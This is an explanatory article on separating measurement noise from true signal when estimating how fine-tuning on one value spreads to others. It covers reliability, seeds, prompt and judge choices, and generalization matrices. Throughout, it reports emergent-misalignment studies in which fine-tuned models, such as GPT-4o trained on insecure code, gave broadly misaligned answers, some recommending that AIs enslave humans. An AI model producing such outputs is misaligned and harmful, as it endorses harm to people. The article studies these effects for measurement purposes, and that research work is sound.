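# Separating measurement noise from true signal in estimates of alignment generalization

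## Fine-tuning effects that spread, and why a weak prediction is hard to read

Fine-tuning is extra training for a language model that can already write. A developer shows the model a fairly small set of examples, often a few thousand, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its replies look more like the examples. Developers do this to make models follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or keep to some value such as honesty. Training a model on one value or behaviour often changes others that the training did not target, and this spread is called alignment generalization.

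The best-known case is emergent misalignment, broad misaligned behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security holes. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers recommended that AIs enslave humans.

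Researchers now try to forecast such side effects before training the model, using the training data or the model's internal activity. They then compare the forecast with the effects they measure after training. When the two agree poorly, the forecast may be bad, or it may be good and the measured effect may be partly an accident of one training run, one set of questions or one way of scoring the replies. The agreement score looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a separate estimate of how noisy the measured effects are.

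### From two models to one number

A fine-tuning effect is the change in a measured behaviour from before fine-tuning to after. To measure one, a researcher writes prompts on which the behaviour could show, gives them to both the original and the fine-tuned model, scores the replies, and subtracts the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's. The researcher scores multiple-choice answers with an answer key and free text with a judge, usually another language model with instructions on what to look for. In the GPT-4o case, the effect is 20 percentage points.

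Nearly every choice in that recipe had reasonable alternatives, such as other prompts, another judge, or a different set of 6,000 flawed coding answers. Training is also partly random. The algorithm shuffles the examples, and many fine-tuning methods add a small set of new weights to the model and start some of them at random values. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices for one training run. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, and the two models may behave differently on the same prompts.

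Sometimes the difference between seeds changes the conclusion. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested each open-source model with two seeds. It counts emergent misalignment as consistent only if the increase was statistically significant on both seeds, and as "inconsistent" if it was significant on just one. A researcher who trained an inconsistent model only once would have concluded that it did or did not show emergent misalignment, depending on the seed.

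### A table of 49 trained and 66 evaluated values

Emergent misalignment concerns one kind of training and one broad outcome. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how training on each value in a list affects many others. They drew the list from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes to describe how its models should behave. From 211 short principles, they kept 66 values that have a clear opposite and that an evaluator can recognise in a single reply. Examples include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone, and fixing only the code the user asked about.

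Liu and colleagues applied two training methods to four base models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies, here 5,000 synthetic ones for each value. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. DPO needed 4,000 suitable pairs per value from public datasets, and only 49 of the 66 values had enough, so the comparison between methods covers only those 49. With eight combinations of model and method, that comparison uses 392 fine-tuned models. Repeating it with a second seed would mean training another 392.

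Liu and colleagues generated evaluation scenarios in which two values conflict. In each scenario, a user makes a request to which one possible response favours the first value and another favours the second. A judge model scores how far the model's response supports a given value. The model's adherence to that value is its average score, between 0 and 1, over all the scenarios that involve the value. After quality filtering, 11,188 scenarios remained, or about 340 per value, since each scenario involves two values.

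The results go into a generalization matrix, a table with trained behaviours as rows, evaluated behaviours as columns and the fine-tuning effect in each cell. The cells here do not hold a plain difference. Write *a* for the adherence to the evaluated value before training on the row's value, and *a′* for the adherence afterwards. Then

- if adherence rises or stays the same, the cell is (*a′* − *a*) / (1 − *a*);
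- if adherence falls, the cell is (*a′* − *a*) / *a*.

Suppose a model's adherence to honest feedback is 0.60, and training on another value raises it to 0.80. That is a gain of 0.20 out of a possible 0.40, so the cell is 0.5. If training on a third value instead lowers adherence from 0.60 to 0.45, the loss is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so the cell is −0.25. A cell of 1 means full adherence after training, and −1 means none.

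The two-part formula replaces an older one that always divided by 1 − *a*. When the original model already adheres almost perfectly, that divisor is close to zero, so a modest loss becomes a large negative number. In one Qwen matrix, the lowest cell is −6.20 under the old formula and −0.79 under the new one.

The new formula still treats noise unevenly. Suppose a value has a starting adherence of 0.90, training has no real effect on it, and chance moves the second measurement by 0.02. The cell is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20 if the measurement rises, but −0.02 / 0.90, or about −0.02, if it falls, so the same amount of noise counts nine times as much upward as downward. All 49 cells in a column also share a single starting measurement *a*, so an error in *a* shifts the whole column together.

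### Three results that nobody can rank yet

Liu and colleagues then tested how well they could predict the matrix without training. They represented each value as a vector, or list of numbers, in several ways, and used the similarity between two vectors to predict how far training on one value would carry over to the other. The most successful vectors came from the model's internal activations while it processed replies for and against a value. Across all pairs of different values, the similarities and the measured cells had a Spearman correlation of 0.45. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With sentence embeddings of the values' written descriptions, the standard way to compare texts by meaning, the correlation was 0.05.

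Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, report a much higher figure for a related task. They used only the training data to predict which of Olmo-3-7B's values would rise or fall during the DPO stage of its ordinary training. They represented each value as a direction in the model's activations and measured how far the preferred replies in the dataset differed from the rejected ones along that direction. The predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741.

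The third result uses a different measure, AUROC. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.801 for a forecaster's estimates of the probability that a given dataset would cause a given failure, such as sycophancy, in a given model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5.

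| Study | What the forecast had to get right | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | How strongly training on one value moves each other value, for 49 trained values | Spearman correlation | 0.45 |
| Sun and colleagues | How far each value moves during one stage of one model's training | Spearman correlation | 0.741 |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether a failure appears, yes or no, in 426 cases | AUROC | 0.801 |

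The scores in the last column can't be compared directly, partly because they use different scales, so they don't show that the field has one weak predictor and two decent ones. If *p* is the share of cases in which the failure appeared, and no two forecasts tie, the Spearman correlation between forecasts and outcomes is (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3*p*(1 − *p*)). The failure appeared in 95 of the 426 cases, so an AUROC of 0.801 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.43. Even a flawless forecaster would get only 0.72, because yes-or-no outcomes leave so many ties. So 0.801 and 0.45 may or may not describe forecasts of similar quality.

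The tasks also differ in difficulty. Sun and colleagues found that most of the value change in Olmo came from the model refusing fewer requests after DPO, and they suspect their method mainly picks up this shift. If a single change moves many values together, a predictor that gets it right also gets much of the ranking right. Liu and colleagues' predictor, by contrast, had to handle 49 different trainings for each model and method.

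Even if someone put all three on one scale and matched them for difficulty, the noise in each target would still be unknown, so we couldn't tell how much room the score of 0.45 leaves for improvement. If a complete repeat of Liu and colleagues' experiment produced a matrix only loosely related to the first, 0.45 might be close to the best possible score. If the repeat reproduced the first matrix almost exactly, most of the possible improvement would remain.

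The evidence in these studies covers other limits or only part of the noise, so it doesn't show which of the three predictors is nearest to its limit. Liu and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.89, but it arises because similarity is the same in both directions and generalization is not. Chen and colleagues checked how often their yes-or-no outcomes would flip if the models' answers were sampled again, but not if the models were retrained. The public Olmo-3-7B went through its DPO stage only once, so it can't show how much results would vary between training runs.

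A smaller pilot suggests that the issue is real. *may research note*, a write-up on Andy Liu's website, describes fine-tuning Olmo-2-7B on nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies, and building a nine-by-nine matrix. When the matrix was rebuilt with four new divisions of the data into training and test sets, its correlation with the original was only about 0.8, even though the procedure and the kind of data were the same. The best activation-based predictor scored 0.32, which looks weak compared with 1 but rather better compared with 0.8, or with the roughly 0.63 obtained by training a second model on the same prohibitions. All of these figures are rough because the matrix has only 72 cells off the diagonal.

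### Variance, correlation and reliability

Being more precise than "rather better" requires a few definitions. The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Variance is zero when all the numbers are equal and grows as they spread out.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. To calculate it, one multiplies each item's deviations from the two means, averages these products, and divides by both standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1. The Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to each number's rank within its set. It suits the studies above because a vector similarity and a matrix cell have no common unit, so a forecast can be expected to get little more than the order right.

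Charles Spearman, the psychologist behind the rank correlation, also worked out in 1904 what measurement error does to correlations. The model that grew from this work is very simple:

observed = true + error.

"True" has a narrow meaning here. It is the average that a researcher would get by repeating the measurement indefinitely, and the error is whatever separates one measurement from that average. If the errors have nothing to do with the true values, the variances add up: observed variance equals true variance plus error variance. Reliability is then the share of the observed variance that is true,

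reliability = true variance / observed variance.

A reliability of 1 means that repeating the measurement would give the same differences between the things measured, and 0 means that all the differences were due to noise.

Here is an invented example. A researcher fine-tunes a model on one value and measures the effect on four others.

| Evaluated value | True effect | Error | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
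| A | 0.00 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.40 | +0.10 | 0.50 |

The variance is 0.025 for the true effects, 0.010 for the errors and 0.035 for the measured effects. Reliability is therefore 0.025 / 0.035, or about 0.71. A perfect predictor, which matches the true effects in the second column exactly, has a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. Its Spearman correlation is 0.80 because the errors swap the ranks of A and B. Both correlations are below 1 only because of the measurement errors.

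If the errors stay the same but the true effects are closer together, at 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.30, reliability drops to 0.38 even though the measurement is exactly as precise as before. The perfect predictor now gets a Pearson correlation of 0.62 and a Spearman correlation of 0.40. Reliability therefore depends on the spread of the true effects as well as on the method. An evaluation that easily separates values with very different effects can be nearly useless for ranking values with similar effects.

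A measurement can be highly reliable and still be wrong. If a judge added 0.05 to every measured effect, every effect in the table would be wrong, but the reliability would stay the same because the variances would not change.

In a real study, a researcher doesn't have the two middle columns, only the measured effects, and can't tell from one set of them how much of the spread is error. The researcher can estimate the error by measuring again and seeing what changes. The repeat could use a new seed with the same data, new prompts for the same trained model, or a new dataset that teaches the same value, and which sources of variation count as error depends on the choice.

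## Deciding which differences count as signal

What to change in a repeat measurement, and what to keep the same, depends on the sentence the researcher wants to write at the end. Suppose a model gives worse advice after fine-tuning on flawed code. The researcher might want to claim any of the following:

- This checkpoint is worse than the original. (A checkpoint is one saved copy of a model's weights.)
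- This dataset does this to this model.
- This kind of data does this to this model.
- This kind of data does this to models in general.

The random seed's effect on a model is part of the signal when a claim is about one checkpoint, because anyone who uses that checkpoint gets exactly those weights. The same effect is noise when the claim is about the dataset, because such a claim is also about what would happen if someone trained on the dataset again. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a set of repeated trainings of the early language model BERT, came with a statistical method for claims that go beyond one checkpoint, which compares training procedures by their average behaviour over seeds.

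The last two claims are broader. A claim about "this kind of data" covers any flawed coding tasks that someone could have produced with the same recipe, so the peculiarities of one set of 6,000 tasks also count as noise. If the claim is about "models in general", the peculiarities of GPT-4o count as noise too.

Seeds, prompts and dataset versions are facets, meaning features of the measurement that could have been different. A facet's levels are replicates if the researcher averages over them, but the facet is a fixed condition if the claim is about one particular level.

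| Claim | Seed | Prompts | Dataset version | Judge | Base model | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint is worse | fixed | replicate | fixed | replicate | fixed | fixed |
| This dataset does this to this model | replicate | replicate | fixed | replicate | fixed | fixed |
| This kind of data does this to this model | replicate | replicate | replicate | replicate | fixed | fixed |
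| This kind of data does this to models in general | replicate | replicate | replicate | replicate | replicate | fixed |

Each row has one more source of noise than the row above it, and the new source takes more work to check. New prompts only require more answers from an existing model. A new seed requires another training run, and a new dataset version requires new data as well.

Many studies have data that support only the top row but word their conclusions as if the data supported a lower one. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models once on each of thirteen datasets, using a single seed. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers and the same seed. They argue that sharing a seed rules out training randomness as an explanation for a difference between the two models, but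 it only cancels effects that the seed has on both models alike. Another seed could still have produced a larger or smaller difference.

### A rule to apply before seeing the data

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) classifies a facet as a replicate if its levels are interchangeable and the reported result does not specify a level. If the result does specify one, as in "accuracy with two examples", the facet is a fixed condition and each level gets its own result. When in doubt, the paper treats the facet as fixed.

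It is best to decide which differences count as signal before the analysis. A researcher who waits can find a reason to treat the one seed that spoiled the result as a special case, or to average two conditions that disagree.

The rule does not depend on how much a facet changes the results. Two seeds may produce very different models and still be interchangeable, because researchers aren't interested in a dataset's effect under one particular seed. Prompts are usually interchangeable too, but Kishore (2026) points out in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that rewording a prompt to add a scoring criterion creates a different instrument, and averaging over both versions would mix two questions.

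Differences between judge models are harder to classify as signal or noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random draws but the judge model as fixed, because researchers usually pick a judge deliberately and don't want to generalise to other judges. That works if the result is reported "as scored by this judge". A headline such as "training on flattery makes models dishonest" doesn't mention a judge, so the table above counts judges as replicates.

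Kishore shows how much this choice can affect reliability, using simulated ratings averaged over four prompt wordings and three judge models. The same ratings have a reliability of 0.93 if the three judges represent any capable judge, and 0.98 if they are the only judges of interest. Kishore allows the higher figure only for claims about those three judges.

Every row of the table holds training method fixed because it is normally reported with results, and the matrices that Liu and colleagues measured support keeping it separate. Pairs of matrices from different base models but the same method had Spearman correlations of 0.87 to 0.94, while pairs from different methods had correlations of only 0.58 to 0.69. But the DPO and SFT runs also used different data, and the DPO runs started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, while the SFT runs started from the raw base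 models. "Method" here therefore means the whole training recipe, and the lower correlations don't show that the DPO algorithm itself was responsible.

### What averaging can hide

Li and Ni's main example ranks language models on 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy. They asked every question under 16 prompt configurations, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. They did this both with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with two (two-shot). They treated wording and option order as replicates and the number of examples as a fixed condition.

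Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points zero-shot but led by 16.6 points with two examples. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen2-1.5B a 6.4-point lead, which matches neither result and has the wrong sign for the zero-shot setting.

Across four benchmarks and 270 pairs of models, Li and Ni found 16 such reversals, and averaging the settings produced a single winner in 15 of them. Fifteen of the 16 reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, so they are not independent findings. On ARC-Easy, much of that model's difficulty came from the format of the examples. When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier chat turns instead of as text before the question, its two-shot accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.89 (with the answer options in their original order). The label "two-shot" was therefore too vague, because it didn't specify how the examples were presented.

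The same thing could easily happen with fine-tuning. If a dataset made one base model more honest and another less honest, the average effect might be close to zero, and a researcher who treated base models as replicates would report that the dataset was harmless.

Keeping conditions apart has a price as well. Li and Ni measured it on simulated benchmarks where they knew the right answer.

| True situation | Settings kept separate | Settings averaged |
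|---|---|---|
| Same model better in both settings | right verdict for 89.5% of pairs | winner found for almost 100% |
| Nearly tied models | right verdict for 4.5% | winner found for 33.3% |
| Ranking reverses between settings | reversal detected for 68.3%, the rest left undecided | one overall winner declared for 64.6%, always wrongly |

Given these numbers, their advice to treat doubtful facets as fixed looks sensible. Missing a real winner is a smaller problem than declaring a false one, and more data can usually correct the miss.

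The advice is less safe when the aim is to estimate reliability. Separating the conditions makes it harder to claim anything when comparing models, but declaring a facet fixed in a reliability estimate takes its variation out of the error and so raises the estimate, as it did in Kishore's example. A researcher who fixes the base model out of caution and then writes about models in general overstates the measurement's reliability, because the higher estimate applies only to the base models tested.

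### Rows, columns and what is left over

A generalization matrix raises a further question about signal, because each cell mixes three things:

- a row effect: some training sets move every behaviour;
- a column effect: some behaviours shift whatever the model was trained on;
- an interaction: this particular training moves this particular behaviour more or less than the row and the column would suggest.

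Here is an invented matrix in which the cells are changes in percentage points.

| Trained on | Admitting mistakes | Avoiding flattery | Protecting privacy | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 9 | 9 | 21 | 13 |
| Brevity | 6 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Caution | −3 | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Column mean | 4 | 10 | 16 | 10 |

The overall mean is 10. Subtracting it from the row means gives row effects of 3, 0 and −3, so honesty training raises everything a little more than average. The column effects are −6, 0 and 6. For the interaction, one takes both means away from each cell and adds the overall mean back, since it has been subtracted twice:

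interaction = cell − row mean − column mean + overall mean.

For honesty training and flattery, this is 9 − 13 − 10 + 10 = −4. Honesty training did reduce flattery, but by 4 points less than one would expect from a training set that raises everything by 13 on average. The full set of interactions is:

| Trained on | Admitting mistakes | Avoiding flattery | Protecting privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 2 | −4 | 2 |
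| Brevity | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Caution | −4 | 2 | 2 |

Every row and column now adds up to zero. Of the variance in the original matrix, 63% comes from the columns, 16% from the rows and 21% from the interaction. (If the matrix lacks its diagonal, as it does when a study excludes the effect of training a value on that value itself, simple subtraction no longer separates the three parts cleanly, and one has to fit the row and column effects by least squares.)

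A predictor that does not use the training data and forecasts the column means (4, 10 and 16) in every row has a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with the matrix. Adding the row means raises this to 0.89. Neither version contains any information about which training affects which behaviour beyond those averages. A predictor that gets the interaction exactly right but omits the row and column means scores only 0.46, so the usual measure ranks the only predictor with pair-specific information last.

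*Interaction Concordance Index* (2025), a paper on predicting how strongly drugs bind to their targets, makes the general point that any predictor that only adds a score for the drug to a score for the target misses the interaction between them entirely.

*The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) reports an extreme case from biology. GEARS is a neural network that predicts the activity of thousands of genes in a cell after an experimenter disables one of them. Across 509 genes whose disabling was not in its training data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with the measurements. But most genes hardly react, so a model can score very well by predicting their normal activity. When Gao looked only at the changes from normal, the correlation fell to 0.076. Predicting the same average change whichever gene was disabled gave 0.267. Subtracting the starting level, as is done to calculate a fine-tuning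 effect, therefore doesn't remove column effects.

### The same pattern in language models

In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) told a teacher model to love one of 30 colours, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. They repeated this for each colour and measured how the student's preference for all 30 colours changed. At step 43, early in training, "blue" had become less likely for 29 of the 30 teacher colours. Before training, the model had given "blue" a probability of 88.5% among the 30 colours, so it had plenty of room to fall.

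At that stage the matrix was close to one pattern repeated 30 times, with little pair-specific structure to predict. Differences between particular pairs of colours grew later. Zhao and Zhong subtracted row and column means before they tested any predictor, so a predictor that captured only the overall effect of "blue" would not have scored any higher for it. The correlation of one of their best predictors rose from 0.15 at the early stage to 0.74 by the end of training.

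Subtracting the means doesn't fully isolate what one might call specific effects. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without training, by adding a vector to its activations while it writes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and measured the effects on 67. The size of a side effect depended mainly on the measured behaviour, but its direction depended on the pair of steered and measured behaviours. A behaviour that swings widely in both directions can have a column mean near zero, so subtraction would leave those swings in the interaction. A single broad pattern, roughly long and helpful answers against short ones, explained about 64% of the variance. Knowing whether an intervention makes the model wordier may therefore be enough to predict much of the interaction in such a matrix.

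Which of the three parts counts as signal depends on the claim. A developer choosing between datasets may care most about the row effects, though row averages can mislead. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers could differ greatly in which of eight kinds of misbehaviour they showed. A developer deciding which behaviours to re-test after any fine-tuning needs the column effects. A claim that training on one value carries over to another in particular is about the interaction.

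Liu and colleagues describe their task in those terms, but they calculated their correlation of 0.45 without removing row and column effects from the matrix. The correlation could reflect good knowledge of the pairs, or partly an ability to spot values that rise regardless of the training. Similarly, the high correlations between base models could arise largely because the same values rise in all of them.

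Noise affects the three parts differently. A row mean averages over 66 columns, which cancels errors in single cells, but the whole row comes from one trained model, so the seed's effect on that model remains. A column mean averages over 49 trained models but keeps any error in their shared starting measurement. The interaction keeps nearly all of each cell's noise, so separating that noise from real differences between pairs requires repeated training runs and an estimate of how much variance comes from each source.

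## How far results move with seeds, prompts, training data and judges

### Asking a limited number of questions

The easiest noise to calculate comes from the limited number of replies in an evaluation. Suppose a judge gives each reply a 1 if it is misaligned and a 0 if it isn't, and a reply is misaligned with probability *p*. The average score is then *p*, so a 1 lies 1 − *p* away from the average and a 0 lies *p* away from it. The variance of a single score is

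*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The variances of independent scores add up, so the total of *n* scores has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* to get the misalignment rate divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the binomial standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A rate of 25%, measured from one reply to each of 200 prompts, has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or 3.1 percentage points. About 95% of such measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 6 points, of the true rate.

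The estimated effect of fine-tuning also includes the error in the original model's rate. If that rate was 10% on a separate set of 200 prompts, its standard error is 2.1 points. The fine-tuned model's rate has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the standard error of the 15-point increase is √(3.1² + 2.1²), or 3.7 points. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 22 points. If both rates are near 25%, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points, and a researcher couldn't tell an 8-point increase from no change.

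In practice both models usually answer the same prompts, and each model may answer each prompt several times. How much this helps depends on where the noise comes from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from the choice of questions from the noise in the sampled answers. Here are three ways in which 200 prompts could produce a rate of 25%, with the standard error in percentage points:

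| Chance of a misaligned reply | One reply per prompt | Ten replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on every prompt | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 50% on half the prompts, 0% on the rest | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 100% on a quarter of the prompts, 0% on the rest | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Sampling more replies per question removes most of the noise in the top row, where all of it comes from sampling replies, but none of the noise in the bottom row, where all of it comes from the choice of questions.

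Wang measured both kinds of noise across many benchmarks and found that, when two models answer the same questions, the noise from sampled answers is usually the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be told apart if the analysis ignores that both took the same test. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

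Comparing two models prompt by prompt reduces noise when they tend to fail on the same prompts, because the differences between prompts partly cancel. This probably doesn't carry over to emergent misalignment. If the original model never gives a misaligned answer, nothing cancels, and the choice of prompts adds as much noise to the estimated effect as it does to the fine-tuned model's misalignment rate.

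Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found in *Position*, a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, that many studies of emergent misalignment use only about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. With eight questions and 50 replies to each, putting *n* = 400 into the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points at a rate of 25%. But if half the questions have a 50% chance of a misaligned reply and the rest have none, the real standard error is 9 points for any claim that goes beyond those eight questions.

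### Training again with another seed

Sampling more replies from a trained model can't show what a second training run would have produced. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives some idea, because it trained 12 open models with two seeds each. For each seed, it trained one version on insecure code and a control on secure code, and both completed 240 unfinished sentences three times. The table shows the difference in alignment between the two versions, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

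| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned on both seeds. Three did so on one seed, and the other seven showed no significant difference on either.

The count of inconsistent models overstates how much the seeds disagree. All three of these models moved in the same direction on both seeds, and getting one significant result and one non-significant result doesn't show that the two differ. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base counts as inconsistent because its 1.34 was not significant, although Qwen3-235B's 1.02 was. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 was clearly misaligned on both seeds, but the second effect was nearly 50% larger than the first.

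The second seed also gave the larger effect in all five models. If a seed puts the training examples in the same order for every model, that order may have shifted all five results in the same direction, but two seeds are too few to tell.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek. They tested it on 1,000 Greek questions, always taking the model's most likely next word so that sampling added no noise. After building several new training sets to improve the score, they ran one recipe three times, changing only the seed.

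| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point gap was larger than any data or recipe effect they had measured from single runs, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Their test has a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way, so the usual error bar would not have indicated a gap this large.

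The standard deviation between the three runs is 4.4 points, but with so few runs its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The number of runs needed to detect an effect grows with the square of the standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% probability would take about 11 runs per recipe. The same formula gives 3 runs if the true standard deviation is 2.3 points and about 400 if it is 27.7. With only two runs, the interval would be much wider, from 0.45 to 32 times the estimated standard deviation.

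Two of the three runs scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7, which looks more like an occasional failure than an even scatter. The third run often left out the requested answer line, and its logic score was about 20 points below the others. But all three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A standard deviation measured on accuracy therefore can't be assumed to apply to other behaviours, even in the same models.

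Random seeds also affect results on ordinary language tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.07 points on a test of spotting duplicate questions and 18.22 points on one version of a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Individual answers changed even when average scores were stable. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation was only 0.24 points, but models trained with two different seeds typically gave different answers to 5% of the questions.

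### Runs that seem to agree

In contrast to these results, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that differences between training runs nearly disappeared. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, which set the size of each training step. They then measured the largest gap between any two runs on a scale from 0 to 100, using question sets of different sizes.

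| Number of questions | Largest gap in alignment | Largest gap in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Each model answered every question 100 times, so noise in the sampled answers can't explain a gap of 14 points. The runs must have differed on particular questions, and those differences cancelled out over a larger set, much as they did in BoolQ. If the gaps came only from the choice of questions, they would have shrunk by a factor of about 3.7 between 24 and 320 questions. They shrank by more than that, so there is no sign of a lasting difference between the runs.

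The gap in the table provides little information about seeds, although it seems hard to reconcile with the seed results. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of runs only if the better-aligned model also had the lower training loss, meaning that it had learned the risky advice better. Usually, the better a model learned the advice, the more misaligned it became, and training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84 on the 320 questions. The table therefore excludes every pair in which the more misaligned model had the lower loss, however much the two models differed in alignment. They also varied the schedule rather than the seed.

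The two sets of results might differ because of when training stopped. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* saved checkpoints throughout its training runs of about 40 steps and found that misalignment appears late. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. The three inconsistent models each became misaligned on only one seed, and only after steps 28, 32 and 36. On the other seed, training may have stopped before misalignment became large enough to detect. The financial-advice runs lasted about 300 steps on data that misaligns models strongly, so misalignment had probably become detectable in all of them. If so, the seed matters most when training stops near the onset of misalignment and much less when training continues well beyond it.

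That explanation fits the numbers, but nobody has tested it directly. A good test would train about ten seeds of one recipe and score every model on larger and larger sets of questions. The variance between runs should follow

observed variance = true variance between runs + question noise / number of questions.

If the observed variance keeps falling towards zero as questions are added, the runs differ only on particular questions. If it levels off above zero, the remaining variance is the seed's real contribution. Repeating the calculation at several checkpoints would show whether that contribution peaks near the onset. Evaluation noise alone is unlikely to explain the Greek result, where 7.7 points remained after 1,000 questions.

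### Changing the training data

A new version of a dataset can change a conclusion for reasons unrelated to what the data was meant to teach. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and safe answers to the same 6,000 financial questions. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to undo most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when trained on risky answers again. A small amount of good data seemed to have made the model resistant to misalignment.

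The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the realigned model's apparent resistance largely disappeared, and they could misalign it again. They tested only one base model, on eight questions with 50 replies each, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the qualitative result reversed, which is a larger change than one would expect from a slightly different estimate of the same effect.

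Averaging over several datasets wouldn't necessarily have caught this problem. If every new dataset came from the same prompt to the same writing model, every version might have had long safe answers. The results would then agree closely but all be misleading in the same way. To find such a bias, a researcher has to change how the data is made, for example by changing the prompt or the writing model.

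Harmless data can also produce some misalignment. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, the judge rated 5.88% of the coherent replies as misaligned. The rate was 4.52% after fine-tuning on crude but innocuous toilet humour. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment even after training on the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions, although the lowest-rated answers produced more. A misalignment rate of about 5% after training on bad advice may therefore have little to do with the advice being bad. This background effect varies between studies, and the harmless controls used by Domingues and colleagues showed almost none.

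There is much less evidence on ordinary variation between datasets of the same kind. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained on 15,607 examples chosen for their well-structured reasoning and on the same number chosen at random. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, and training on the full set of 62,562 gave 69.5. They concluded that selection has no effect. But the three scores are oddly close. If independent runs varied with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, three of them would fall within half a point of one another less than 1% of the time. Either this was luck or the seed noise in that recipe was much smaller than that.

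### Rewording prompts and replacing the judge

The choice of evaluation questions can change the headline misalignment rate more than threefold. Betley and colleagues reported a 20% rate for GPT-4o on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out. No standard error covers this difference, because the formula assumes that the questions were chosen without looking at the answers.

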